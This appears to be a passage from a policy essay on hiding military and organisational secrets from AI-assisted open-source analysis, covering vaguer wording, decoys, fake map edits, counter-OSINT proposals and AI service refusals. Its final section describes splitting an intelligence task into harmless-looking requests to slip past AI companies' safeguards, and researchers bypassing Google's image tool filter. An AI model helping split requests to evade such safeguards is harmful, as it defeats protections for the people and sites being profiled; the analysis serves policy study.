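The pilot shows that soldiers post a great deal they shouldn't, but the army has not said how many alerts were false or how many dangerous posts Morpheus missed, so we can't tell how well it works. Morpheus doesn't cover reservists or private accounts. If it judges each post separately, as the published descriptions suggest, it will also miss posts that are dangerous only in combination.

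Using AI for an audit can expose the secret. Someone asking whether public records reveal the date of a deployment may have to give the software that date. ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the American government's rules on classified information, addressed part of this problem in a notice of 30 March. The notice bars staff from entering classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet or to other infrastructure outside their agency's control. The ban also covers controlled unclassified information, which agencies must protect even though it is not classified.

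The notice restricts what officials put into AI systems but does not cover what other people's AI systems could infer from records that agencies release. Under further guidance issued in September, which ISOO (2026) summarises on its blog, agencies should protect controlled information consistently while also sharing it where appropriate, including for use with AI.

### Removing a fact or making it vaguer

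Once an audit has found a revealing sentence, the owner can delete it or make it less specific. Al Ameen, who used invented companies to show how often a right answer is only a guess, also compared these two defences. The test used 188 private facts, each planted in a single sentence of a company's public record. One sentence said the board of directors had final approval over major decisions. The vaguer version, which was still true, replaced "the board of directors" with "senior governance".

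The table gives the number of facts that each of four language models could still find:

| Change to the record | Characters changed | Gemma 4 | Llama 3.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 114 | 134 | 126 | 158 |
| Vaguer wording | 12,612 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion | 21,111 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added neutral sentences | 10,252 | 119 | 147 | 134 | 162 |

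Vaguer wording worked as well as deletion and changed 40% fewer characters, although the software still deleted text for two facts. A vague sentence is about as likely under several different answers, so vaguer wording lowers the likelihood ratio. Adding harmless sentences did not help, because the revealing sentence was still there.

This was an easy test because each fact had only one source. Suppose a press release names a company's supplier, and a reader could also work out the name by combining a job advertisement with a customs record. To hide the name, the company has to change both the press release and the job advertisement, because it doesn't control the customs record. In a related test on sixteen invented people, Al Ameen planted two records for each of 32 facts. Deleting one record of each pair left every fact recoverable. Deleting both removed the evidence, but the most common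 answer was still right for 22 of the 32.

Vaguer wording helps conceal how an organisation works or what it intends, which people mostly learn from text. It does much less to hide the existence or location of a building that anyone can photograph. The closest equivalent for a building is to blur the picture, which often attracts attention.

Yandex, the Russian internet company, went further than blurring on its map of the area around Kronstadt, near St Petersburg. It covered missile batteries with copied pieces of forest, according to Meduza's *Yandex digitally added forest to maps to hide Russian military sites* (2026), which cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Strick (2026) points out in *OSINT Field Notes #13* that the repeated patches made the edit conspicuous and that other companies' images showed what was underneath.

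Suppose a map service pastes fake trees over half of a country's missile sites and over one in 100,000 other places. The fake trees then have a likelihood ratio of 50,000, which makes them much stronger evidence of a missile site than an ordinary clearing with some vehicles in it. Blurring can give sites away in the same way. Euromaidan Press' *Russian maps blurred 119 of Russia’s own military sites* describes how reporters from four countries used Yandex's blurs to find sites in the Nordic and Baltic region. Their list, in Nasha Niva (2026), includes fuel and ammunition depots, training grounds and nuclear facilities.

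Marko Eklund, a former Finnish military intelligence officer, told Yle that hiding the Kronstadt site made no operational sense because Ukraine and Western governments have their own sources. The Insider reported that Eklund thought the likely reason was an administrative ban on showing certain sites. Following such a ban can protect an official even if it doesn't keep information from an enemy.

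Observers can also detect less obvious changes. Al Ameen mentions investors who estimated a retailer's sales from its order numbers, which went up by one with each order. When the retailer began skipping numbers, the investors detected this by timing their counts.

### Making ordinary weeks look like exceptional ones

An owner can also leave a signal in place and produce it even when the activity it usually indicates is not happening. This is part of signature management, which means deliberately changing the traces others use to recognise an activity. This method mainly protects timing and intent, because observers can still see that the force exists and where it is.

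The constantly transmitting teletype link of the Vietnam War did this almost perfectly for one signal, since a machine can easily send meaningless characters. Most signals are harder to imitate. Raising a signal's frequency from 20% to 40% of ordinary weeks means staging it in about ten extra weeks a year, and if the signal is cancelled leave, soldiers will soon resent it.

Staging each signal separately may not be enough. Suppose a real operation produces all five signals together in 60% of cases, and the owner stages each signal in 60% of ordinary weeks, but on unrelated schedules. All five then coincide in about 8% of ordinary weeks, so seeing them together still has a likelihood ratio of nearly 8. Software that links many sources is well suited to noticing such coincidences. A full exercise makes better cover because it produces the signals together, but it costs far more.

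The evidence for this method comes mostly from operations that achieved surprise, such as Ukraine's attack on Kursk, so it does not show how often cover fails.

### Decoys and false signals

A decoy imitates the signals that would normally reveal a secret, so that observers draw a false conclusion. If a commander sets out four convincing dummy launchers and one real one, an observer who can't tell them apart has a one-in-five chance of picking the real one. Decoys can protect location, timing or intent, as when American bombers flew west in June 2025 to distract from those flying east. Decoys also make observers less likely to trust genuine signals later.

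Whether a decoy works depends on how the observer reasons, which its owner often doesn't know. Al Ameen tested this on the private activity logs of sixteen invented people. One program estimated when each person usually woke and went to sleep by taking the most common hour of their first and last activity each day. Decoy software added about 14 searches per person at misleading hours, which reduced the program's correct answers from 21 of 32 to 11. The same number of searches at random times reduced them only to 20.

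A second program, which used the median hour instead, improved from 16 correct answers to 18. In a made-up 30-day month, for example, someone who usually gets up at 7 a.m. is first active at 7 on 12 days, at 8 on 10 days and at 9 on 8 days. The most common hour is 7 and the median is 8. Adding fake searches at 4 a.m. on 13 days, spread fairly evenly over the month, makes 4 the most common hour but moves the median to 7, the correct answer.

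Planned deletions transferred almost as badly, cutting the first program's correct answers from 21 to 13 but the second's only from 16 to 15. An observer with an older copy of the log could remove the added searches. The test used simple estimators and invented people, but a military deception has the same problem if it fools satellite analysts while the enemy relies on intercepted radio.

Russian propaganda videos show how a false signal can pass one check and fail another. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* examines altered clips of soldiers raising flags in Ukrainian settlements. Checking the location doesn't expose the alterations, because the footage often does show part of the settlement. Analysts have to look closely at the soldiers and the flags. One flag, for example, appears to melt into a roof.

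Efforts to mislead can also create new signals. Jamming satellite navigation can send a drone off course, but the jammer has to transmit. CSIS reports that Ukraine has found and targeted Russian forces by their jamming, using data from HawkEye 360, an American company whose satellites detect radio signals.

### Proposals for "counter-OSINT"

Some writers want governments to organise deception of this kind. Ray Goswami's *Counter-OSINT and Its Implications for India's Security Strategy* (2026), published by a Delhi think tank, defines counter-OSINT as manipulating open sources to deceive an adversary. Methods include false location data, forged documents, invented online profiles and altered satellite pictures.

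Ray Goswami's main military example is Ukraine's "Kherson First" campaign of 2022, whose messages encouraged Russian commanders to expect an attack in the south. Ukraine did attack Kherson, but it also attacked in the north-east, around Kharkiv, where Russia was poorly prepared. Russia would have seen genuine preparations around Kherson whatever anybody posted online, so it is hard to tell how much the false messages added.

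Ray Goswami proposes that India set up a small body, secret at first, under the National Security Council Secretariat to check intelligence assessments for planted material. Private companies would form the first line of defence by collecting open data and countering hostile information campaigns. Ray Goswami argues that a public agency would attract partisan suspicion. Sweden took that risk in 2022 when it openly set up a Psychological Defence Agency to counter disinformation.

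The defensive half of the Indian proposal is more convincing. Analysts need to check whether a photograph's location data is genuine, and a specialist team could do this for several agencies. India's parliament or courts would find it difficult to supervise a secret network that also planted false information. The paper gives examples of deception but does not estimate how often it works.

### Moving, scattering and acting quickly

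Splitting a force into small groups weakens the traces at each place, and moving the groups makes old pictures less useful. Both help hide the force's location, but there is little public evidence of how well they work against AI. In one small case, Western maps showed missile batteries near Kronstadt in pictures taken before April 2026 but not in later ones, and Yle suggested that the mobile launchers had moved. If so, the move hid them better than the fake forest did, though concealment may not have been the reason for it.

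Spreading out troops and sites is less effective against frequent radar images. CSIS reports that images from the Finnish company ICEYE helped Ukraine locate more than 7,000 Russian sites and troop positions within months. Moving also offers less protection when the route is predictable. When merchant ships in the Red Sea switched off their transponders, Yemen's Houthis could still estimate their positions from earlier tracks, because ships tend to follow the most efficient route. A less predictable route would take longer and burn more fuel.

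Another option is to act before observers have interpreted what they see. An organisation that can finish preparing in a single day leaves little time for a response, even if every signal is public. Delaying publication can also help, for example if the Navy announces a port visit after the ship has left. This approach protects timing and sometimes intent, but it can't hide a force that needs weeks to assemble. AI probably weakens this defence more than the others, because it lets observers interpret signals faster.

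In Small Wars Journal, Jared Martin proposes that American special forces gain time by acting faster themselves, with open-source analysts in their teams and battalion commanders or more junior officers allowed to act on public information.

In a paper, Ray Goswami cautions that analysts often write the first report on a crisis within minutes, mostly from open sources, and that decision-makers tend to cling to the first account they hear. A false signal can therefore do the most harm just when Martin wants commanders to act. A reasonable compromise is to let commanders move troops or send a reconnaissance drone based on public information, but to require independent confirmation before they fire.

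### What concealment costs

Restricting too much information slows an organisation down. A company that stops advertising jobs will struggle to hire, and a unit that needs approval for every message will coordinate badly. Some of the harm also falls on outsiders, which gives the organisation less reason to consider it.

Arms control depends on countries being able to see one another's weapons. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to use deliberate concealment to stop the other side checking compliance. A country that hides a missile site from satellites, or builds convincing dummies, makes limits on weapons harder to verify. The same would apply to an agreement on AI that relied on pictures of data centres.

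Altered commercial pictures would do more harm to public researchers than to governments with their own satellites. On 30 July 2026, Google Earth introduced a tool that let users create realistic fake satellite images from a text description. FAS's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) warns that a government could ask a map company under its influence to edit an image of a new missile silo until the silo no longer looked suspicious. Unlike a blur, a good edit might not prompt anybody to look for a second picture.

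Fakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence. In March 2026 the Tehran Times published a picture that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Strick recounts how DW traced the location to a naval base in Bahrain and found that the picture of the damage was AI-generated. Other satellite images showed that an Iranian attack really had damaged the base.

Deleting soldiers' posts can protect their unit but also remove evidence of what it did. In *Israel’s ‘Morpheus’ AI System* (2025), Misbar asks whether the system could block evidence of war crimes. The army could reduce this risk by keeping a sealed copy of every post it orders a soldier to delete and letting independent investigators see the copies.

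False signals can endanger bystanders too. Ray Goswami notes that false satellite-navigation signals affected many flights at Delhi's airport in late 2025, and suggests that doctored ship-tracking data could send a drone towards the wrong vessel. It is also generally illegal for companies to mislead investors about important facts. Al Ameen's rules for the defence tests ruled out such misleading statements and flagged decoys that other people might act on. For example, a fake job advertisement might confuse a rival, but it would also waste applicants' time.

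### Limits on what AI services will compile

AI companies could help by refusing to combine information about a military unit or a private person. Some models already refuse part of this work, as GPT-4o did when Chen and colleagues asked it for profiles. Refusals make the work slower and more expensive, which may be enough to stop a casual stalker, but they don't change how strongly any public signal supports an inference.

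AI companies' safeguards are less likely to stop an intelligence service, which can divide the job into requests that look harmless. It might ask one AI tool to translate a local newspaper, another to count vehicles in a picture and a third to put dates in order. A company could log requests and look for accounts that repeatedly ask about the same base, much as a database operator can watch for suspicious combinations of queries, but it would see only the requests its own customers send.

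Open models, which anyone can download and run privately, weaken the limits further because no company sees the requests. Al Ameen tested four models on finding facts planted in news articles. The two that can run on an ordinary consumer machine found 51% and 62% of the facts, and the two online models found 58% and 73%. For simple reading, then, a searcher refused by every online service would lose little. The gap may be wider for harder work, such as linking clues across thousands of sources.

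Refusals can also hinder defenders, because a security officer who asks what the internet reveals about a base sends much the same request as a spy would. An AI company could give verified organisations more freedom to audit themselves, but it would have to confirm that they own what they are asking about.

Companies have more control over features that run only on their own computers than over downloadable models, because they cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded. Google had said that its satellite-image tool would not create pictures on harmful topics, but within hours researchers had used it to make images of bomb craters, crowds of refugees and a missile silo. Google suspended the tool the next day.
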